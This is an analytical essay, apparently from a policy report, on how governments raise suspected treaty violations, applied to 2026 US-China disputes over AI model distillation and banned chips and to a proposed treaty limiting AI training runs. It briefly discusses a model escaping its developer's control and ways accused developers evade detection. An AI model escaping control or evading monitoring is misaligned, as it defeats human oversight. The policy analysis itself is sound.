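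Silence does similar long-term harm. If states learn that a government ignores violations it does not expect to stop, they gain by appearing stubborn. In the third situation, a private protest is worth 7 less than silence, but it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a later, equally important breach by more than 7 percentage points. A public charge would have to reduce that chance by 41 points. At least with these numbers, Iklé's argument about deterrence supports private protests in hopeless cases more strongly than public ones.

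The formula also leaves out the value of warning allies and the public. If that value were more than 34 in the third situation, a public charge would be better than a private approach.

The estimates may be biased. Officials who want to avoid a quarrel can set r low, and those who want to leave the treaty can set p high, without saying anything that others can prove false. A partial remedy is to have analysts with no stake in the policy estimate the chance of a breach before anyone discusses the response. Other officials can then estimate the chance that each kind of pressure would work, and write down their reasons so someone can check them if the case comes up again.

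## How do governments voice suspicions about rival AI programs now?

No treaty limits the training of AI systems, so no government can yet accuse another of breaking one. But during 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models and of training on chips that American law bars them from buying. China never agreed to obey American export controls, and the rules against copying are mostly American developers' terms of use. The United States therefore had no treaty commission to complain to, just as it had none for Pakistan in the 1980s, but it still had to decide how much to reveal, to whom and when.

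### The copying charge

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers often distill their own models, but the big American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and other Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar charge, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). President Trump was due in Beijing the next month. PC Gamer reported that a White House memorandum referred to "information indicating" deliberate campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy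 called the charge "pure slander".

The next day the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments, and it sent a separate demarche to Beijing, according to Reuters' *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). Reporters obtained the cable almost at once. Because the demarche came after the public charge, China could not respond by restraining its companies without seeming to yield. But the United States also wanted to influence potential customers, whom a confidential complaint to Beijing would not have warned. GMA Network's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* quotes the cable's stated purpose, which was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and prepare for possible follow-up.

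Lawfare was unimpressed, comparing the American response to the ineffective measures of the past 20 years against Chinese theft of intellectual property.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose quality surprised the American industry. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 27 July China's commerce ministry replied that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). The ministry called the American accusations baseless and an example of "artificial intelligence hegemonism".

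The countercharge may well be true, since distillation is common throughout the industry. But several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use, and DeepSeek's license for its R1 model expressly permits distillation. Unlike a Chinese company that distilled Claude against Anthropic's rules, an American company that distilled R1 would have broken no rule.

### The September advisory

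The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies. The agencies say the companies together extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

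| Company | Period | What the agencies say it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
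| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

The agencies also allege that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They say that when an American company blocked one route, the accused companies' software switched to another.

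This is much more specific than the American charge against Russia in 2014, which did not name the missile. But the agencies give only their conclusions about each company, not the records behind them. An American developer can see in its logs that a group of accounts sent millions of suspicious requests, but not who was behind a reseller or whether anyone used the answers to train a particular model. To establish that, the agencies would need to find telltale similarities between the two models or have a source inside the Chinese company, whom they would have an obvious reason not to reveal.

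Because the claims are specific, outsiders can check some of them, and the dates in one are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of the two Chinese models and given the wrong dates. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly used also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes give a skeptical government an easy reason to doubt the main charge, though they don't refute it.

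The agencies worded their claim about Beijing carefully, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than saying that the government ordered or helped them. In 2015 President Xi Jinping had promised President Obama that China would not conduct or "knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. A government can be aware of something without supporting it, so the advisory does not quite accuse China of breaking that promise. The wording also lets Beijing rein in the companies without admitting wrongdoing.

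The agencies published their warning about two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. At a press conference the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" but also called for more cooperation on AI, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) adds that China complained of double standards. It is not clear whether the agencies chose the date to pressure Xi or published when they were ready. Bessent's comment on the day of publication that China distills American models and "can never get ahead of us" did not help the warning, because a company that hears this may conclude that the American government is not worried enough to punish it.

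### DeepSeek's chips

On 23 February a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official released no evidence and spoke anonymously, which let the administration publicize the charge without formally making it.

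Naming the region gave outsiders little to check. Satellite photos of a data center can't show which chips are inside, just as they could not show how much fuel the 9M729 missile held. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* also reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells, but the same officials may have spoken to both news organizations.

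The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips from the model before releasing it. This may be right, but it makes the charge harder to disprove, because the most obvious test for outsiders is to look for those signs in the released model. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and that using them would normally leave visible signs 80% of the time. If the released model shows none, the observer's estimate should fall to 17%. If DeepSeek is removing the signs, so that they would be visible only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

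### What the leaders agreed

The two governments kept talking about AI despite the accusations. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent, who had threatened sanctions in July, worked on a communication channel for AI incidents in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the incident channel and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. It does not mention distillation, chips or any procedure for complaints.

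Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel seems to be meant for reporting a government's own accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, rather than for accusing the other side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what would justify an alert or what would happen after one.

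Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This comes closer to a rule that one side could accuse the other of breaking, though it concerns the use of AI, not its training. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

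Neither government has announced a confidential channel for complaints about the other's AI programs. The United States can still send a demarche, as it did in April, or raise a complaint in the new dialogue. But unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, the dialogue has no agreed text that either side could accuse the other of violating. If an American official complained there about distillation, a Chinese official could reply that China had never agreed to prevent it.

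### What has publicity changed?

The American agencies say the copying continued after the accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic had named Chinese developers early in the year, and the White House made its own accusations in April. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train a model it released in July, and Z.AI was extracting data from GPT-5.5 as late as mid-2026. The companies might have copied more if nobody had accused them, but there are no public figures to check this against.

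The advisory announced no penalties, and the sanctions that Bessent threatened were not among the announced results of either summit. The advisory's three main recommendations are all defensive. The agencies told American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so the answers are less useful for training.

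On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can rent remotely. The charge against DeepSeek may have contributed, but the restrictions also followed a scandal over spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, and officials had been arguing about chip sales to China for years. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a test of the improvement in relations.

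In April the State Department asked its diplomats to approach allies, but there is little sign that allies have changed their policies. American cyber agencies often issue warnings jointly with allied governments, but only the three American agencies signed the September advisory. Allies may doubt the evidence, or accept it and see no reason to give up cheap and capable models. NATO was slow to endorse the charge about the 9M729, so a few months of silence does not mean much.

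China's replies changed little between April and September, and the quarrel did not prevent the talks the United States wanted. Washington accused Chinese developers shortly before planned summits in May and September, and China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. China probably found it easier to agree because Washington had accused companies instead of the Chinese government. The American demand was also vague. The Soviet Union knew it had to tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar to get START, but nobody publicly told China what it had to do about distillation or what it would get in return.

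Publicity also carried some of the usual risks. The agencies listed the signs they want American companies to look for, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and anyone trying to avoid detection can read the same list. They also said that distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model, which might encourage a developer in a third country to try it, especially if it sees that the accused companies have suffered no serious penalty. But a warning that reaches every reseller and cloud provider could hardly have stayed secret, and the agencies said that Chinese developers were already checking for altered answers.

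### Companies hold much of the evidence

In the nuclear cases, most of the important evidence came from satellites, intercepted signals and spies that governments controlled. But much of the evidence of distillation is in the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies, which can publish it whenever they like. They did so before the White House made its accusation, so the American government could no longer raise the matter with China before the public heard about it.

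Chip makers also hold evidence. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, described Nvidia's records in a letter to the commerce secretary. He wrote that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek improve its R1 model on H800 chips, a less powerful type that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). A single legislator could publicize a company's records, as Frank Church revealed the Soviet brigade in Cuba.

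These companies also have commercial reasons to speak or stay quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese developers they accuse of copying, whose models are often much cheaper. An accusation may discourage customers from switching and persuade officials to restrict the competition. A chip maker has the opposite incentive, because reporting that its products have reached a forbidden buyer may reduce its sales and invite an investigation. Officials who rely on what companies volunteer may therefore hear a lot about copying and too little about smuggled chips.

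A government can partly correct for this by requiring companies to report certain facts confidentially, or by asking them to delay publication while diplomats approach the other side. A company may find a delay hard to accept if it believes a competitor is selling a copy of its best model. Even if one company agrees to wait, another that has found the same accounts may publish.

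## What would change if the suspected breach were covert AI training?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI training, but several researchers have proposed one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. They fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and want governments to stop anyone from building it until there is a safe way to do so. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they call their numbers best guesses. But the draft details what a government could do if it suspected a violation.

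### The limits

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval. Smaller runs need no permission.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside declared, monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

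The rule that chips must be declared should make many violations easier to prove. A government that finds 5,000 undeclared chips does not have to show what they were used for, because failing to declare them is already a breach. The ABM Treaty's limits on where large radars could be built worked similarly.

### How the draft would handle a suspicion

A suspicion could come from a government's own intelligence or from somebody inside the project. The draft sets up a technical body with a confidential division to collect such reports. It bans retaliation against whistleblowers, and it obliges governments to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. The procedure then has four steps:

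1. The detecting state notifies the suspected state, and also informs the head of the technical body and the treaty's Executive Council. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.)
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the detecting state can ask the council to look into the matter or to order a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
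3. If the council agrees to an inspection, the suspected state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

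The weak point is the council, which begins with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a ruling against itself. France or India could not do so unless it joined the council, so the two countries best able to break the treaty would be the hardest to inspect.

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

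A veto would still be some evidence of a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states could presume a violation when another state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. Suppose the detecting state is 70% sure of a breach. It thinks a guilty government would block an inspection 90% of the time, and an innocent one with military secrets in the building 30% of the time. A veto would then raise its estimate to about 88%.

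The detecting state could also act without the council. The draft lets any party take protective actions on "credible evidence", though only as a last resort unless time is short. The state must publish an explanation when it begins the action, or as soon as security permits. In an emergency, the first public accusation might therefore come at the same time as an attack on a data center. The council would review the attack afterward, but an attacker that sat on the council could block any criticism.

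The confidentiality rules also contain a conflict. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer in Shanghai who reported a secret training run could not be sure that the body would keep the report from the Chinese government. Many whistleblowers would probably prefer to go directly to a foreign government, which the draft allows. That government would then have the usual reasons not to reveal its source.

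### How AI training differs from the three cases

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | Pakistan's bomb | Covert AI training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders can see | A huge building in the wrong place | A missile, but not its range | An enrichment plant, but not whether anyone has assembled a bomb | A large data center, but not what its chips are computing |
| Time before the breach is complete | Years | Years | Years | Weeks or months |
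| How to undo it | Tear down the radar | Destroy the missiles | Give up the material, though the knowledge remains | Delete the model, though copies may remain |
| Main evidence | Satellite pictures | Mostly secret, probably including test signals | Spies, documents and smuggling cases | Often people, along with chip records and monitoring equipment |
| Who is responsible | The state | The state | The state, working through smugglers | The state or a company |
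| Likely reaction of others | The treaty had no third member | The United States left the treaty | India might test a bomb | Rivals might resume training |

AI training is more like the missile than the radar in how visible it is. The same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts this with chemical weapons inspection, where finding sarin settles the matter because sarin has no civilian use. An AI inspector who finds a cluster of chips still has to judge whether what it produces is dangerous.

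The time available to respond depends on the size of the breach. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,600 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about a week, so a small violation could be over before anyone decided what to do about it. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 H100s for about four months, and Scher and colleagues think data centers of that size are hard to hide. At present, then, the most dangerous runs also take the longest and are the easiest to notice.

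That may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods, which is harder to check than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as violations require less computation, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do.

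A completed breach would be harder to reverse than in any of the three cases. American officials could watch the Krasnoyarsk radar come down, but a government that agreed to delete a model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. The detecting state would have to ask for something else, such as monitoring of the chips that could run the model. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling how people use a dangerous model takes more intrusive measures than stopping its training. The detecting state can therefore ask for much less if it complains during training than if it complains a month after training ends.

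Human sources are likely to matter more than they did in the radar case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways to check compliance, and three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and most of that technology still needs years of development. Few people work on the most advanced models (DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors), so a detailed accusation could quickly lead investigators to its source. A government can reduce this danger by getting the source out of the country before making the accusation. Vladimir Pasechnik was already in Britain when the American and British ambassadors complained to Moscow about biological weapons.

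The violator may also be a company acting without its government's knowledge. The draft makes each government responsible for training runs on its territory and requires it to halt and report any illegal run it discovers. After a private warning, the suspected state could therefore save face by "discovering" the run, shutting it down and taking credit for enforcing the treaty. A guilty government could do the same to hide its own role, but the detecting state might not mind much if the run had really stopped.

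Other states might react more strongly than they did to the nuclear cases. Carnegie and Carson expect exposure to do the most damage when a rule is new and when the violation frightens others, and both would be true here. Few countries have enough chips to train a leading model, so few would violate the treaty in response, but the state that detected the breach would be the most likely to resume training.

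### What delay costs

In the earlier comparison of the three choices, which used invented numbers, a private approach on uncertain evidence was worth 9.5 and a public charge −15.1. Ending the breach was worth 100 however long it took. Suppose instead that the value of ending it falls by 20 a month as the forbidden model nears completion. The private approach is then worth 4.6 if private talks take one month to succeed, and about −0.3 if they take two.

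This weakens the case for long talks more than it strengthens the case for publicity. Even if a successful public charge ended the breach at once, it would need about a 57% chance of success to do better than two months of talks, compared with the 40% assumed in the earlier example. Public charges rarely work that quickly, as the Krasnoyarsk radar case showed. If a charge were also twice as likely to lead another state to start training, its value would fall from −15.1 to about −25.

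Waiting five days for the suspected state's explanation would lose only about 0.8 in value. Waiting for proof would still be worthwhile, but only if the proof came within about six weeks.

### Is there time to respond?

Researchers have studied how to detect violations of an AI agreement far more than what to do next. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on verification and set enforcement aside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could check rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses ambiguous findings in an appendix. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover institutions for disputes and penalties. Iklé complained about much the same imbalance in 1961.

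*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes up Iklé's question by modeling two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own program before the follower catches up.

In Gan's example, a secret program that starts at the beginning of the pause takes 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, so a program that starts later moves faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 if it starts two years in. If the leader took ten months to discover the program, it would have time to respond only if the program had started at the beginning of the pause. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even from the beginning.

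Private talks use up some of this time. Suppose that, two years into the pause, the leader needs four months to detect a violation and one month to restart. It would then have about three weeks for diplomacy.

Gan gives each country these payoffs, which are illustrative:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
| --- | --- |
| It cheats and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
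| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other cheats | 0.6 |

A country caught cheating in time gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2, because the other country resumes racing. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. The threat to resume is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But if monitoring is expensive, the countries may not be willing to pay for enough of it as the time to respond shrinks. In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. This is a problem for longer pauses, such as the five-year one in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation.

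In Gan's model, every finding of a breach is correct. Real governments would have doubts, and the model's payoffs can show how much doubt matters. Suppose the other country would race if the leader restarted, even if it had been innocent. Restarting is then worth 1.0 either way, while waiting is worth 0.6 if there is a breach and 2.5 if there is none. The leader should restart only if it is more than about 79% sure of a breach. At 70%, it would do better to wait and use the time it has to learn more, which is an argument for quick private questions and inspections.

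In the model, being overtaken even briefly also counts as a decisive loss. Gan acknowledges that in the example the leader would still reach the final level of AI first if it resumed on schedule. A secret project would probably have fewer chips than an open one. So there may be more time to respond than the model implies, though a government that believed the worst might act before it knew whether that was true.

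Restarting would also raise a legal problem. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing state has to give up its large chip clusters. That would be far too slow, and a state that restarted in secret would itself be breaking the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center. Suspending the treaty for material breach would be faster, since the law of treaties waives its usual notice period in urgent cases. But the detecting state would still have to give its reasons, so it could not lawfully restart without telling the other parties about the breach.

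### The case for each choice

*Going public.* If other penalties are weak, publicity may be most of the punishment. Finke finds that proposals for AI agreements generally expect a violation to lead to sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council, unless the parties hold keys that can shut down one another's chips. Without such keys, Finke thinks, powerful states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which a violation doesn't damage if it stays secret.

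But a government that expects its secret model to give it a decisive lead may not care much what others think of it. Publicity would also be more dangerous, because rivals who shared that expectation would resume their own training out of fear.

An accusation could also reach people working on the secret project. Scher and colleagues suggest that some of them may be worried about the danger. Engineers who learn that their work breaks a treaty might refuse to continue or come forward with evidence. This could matter more for AI than for a radar, because a few skilled people would be hard to replace. An accusation would have less effect in a country that controls its news and watches its engineers closely.

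The accuser may also lose control of its own response. After a public charge, legislators could demand that their country resume training at once, even if intelligence agencies were only 60% sure of the breach. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects domestic opponents of an AI agreement to exploit technical uncertainty, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did. The public quarrel over the Soviet brigade in Cuba shows how quickly a government can lose control of its response.

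If asked in private, the suspected government may have a good answer. It might not know what one of its companies is doing, or the building might hold a permitted military project. It could also back down easily, since it can stop a training run without demolishing anything and perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

A warning gives a guilty government time to save a copy of the model and prepare for inspectors. The detecting state should therefore probably request an inspection of an undeclared site when it complains, without waiting five days for a reply. It can more safely ask first about a declared site where inspectors already work.

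*Staying silent.* Carnegie and Carson's reasons for hiding a violation apply if pressure would fail and the news would lead others to race. A state that detects a breach may also want to keep an intelligence source in place for a few more weeks. But hiding the breach doesn't make the model less dangerous. Pakistan's bomb remained under Pakistani control, whereas if Scher and colleagues are right, an advanced enough model could escape everyone's control, including that of the state that trained it.

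People who reject that premise may find silence more reasonable. The draft deliberately sets a low limit, so a run slightly above it would probably produce a model no more dangerous than many already in use. A government could settle such a breach quietly, as the Standing Consultative Commission did with late dismantling. The commission could be patient because a few old missile launchers made little difference to the balance of power. This reasoning would not apply to a run a thousand times over the limit.

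A government can also say nothing and sabotage the project, as the United States and Israel reportedly did to Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm. This might gain time without a public quarrel. But the targeted state could mistake the sabotage for the start of a wider attack, and other states would learn nothing about what happens to violators.

### What governments could settle beforehand

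Governments will find it easier to agree on a procedure before any of them is accused. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting alone. But their draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. A suspected state on the council could answer every question on time and then delay the decision on an inspection. The treaty could give the council, say, three days to decide, with the inspection going ahead automatically if it missed that deadline.

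The United States and China would probably resist losing their vetoes, but they might more easily accept a few inspections a year that neither could refuse. Even this could be hard to negotiate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Science alone could not settle how many inspections were enough, so each government's number reflected how much doubt it was willing to accept.

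The parties could also agree to switch off the suspected chips while they talk, much as the United States asked the Soviet Union to stop work at Krasnoyarsk. A ten-day pause would cost an innocent operator some business, but it would delay any covert training on those chips, so the detecting state would no longer lose by waiting for an answer. The draft already requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. But a pause works only for chips whose location the inspectors know.

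Governments need somewhere to make such requests. The AI dialogue between the United States and China could grow into a body like the Standing Consultative Commission if there were a treaty for it to apply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Tsinghua University's CISS, a research center in Beijing, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Such talks could test a complaint procedure on imaginary cases without committing either government to anything.

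The evidence could be easier to share than it was over the 9M729. Daley imagines a treaty under which companies must keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips and send limited reports to a jointly run secretariat. The suspected state would already know about this monitoring, so quoting the records wouldn't expose a spy. Daley also suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test how well the monitoring works. It would publish its conclusions and say how uncertain they are, but keep its methods secret. A similar panel could judge a disputed case.

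Daley warns that even innocent-looking records could show how fast a laboratory works, where its weak points are and which sites serve the military. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rivals less certain and leads them to demand more. Daley therefore wants the inspected country to be able to check exactly what the monitors collected and kept. Records from declared sites would also reveal little about an undeclared one, where the first clue would probably still come from a person or an intelligence agency. The detecting state could then name the place, ask for an inspection and use the inspectors' findings as the public evidence. This would protect the source only if the council accepted a request without seeing everything behind it and the technical body did not have to pass every tip to the accused.

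Fast inspections need inspectors who can understand unfamiliar code in a few days. Uppsala University puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that cannot afford such people would have to borrow them from governments or companies with an interest in the result.

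Finally, the parties could agree on penalties that start mild. Daley writes that a violation discovered only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and would start with closer inspection or suspending market access. A government that is 70% sure could reasonably impose closer inspection, but it should be much surer before restarting its own program or bombing a data center. Mutual shutdown keys, which Scher and colleagues mention as an option, would act faster than sanctions. But they would also let one country switch off the other's chips by mistake or for advantage, so both would want strict rules on who could use a key and for how long.
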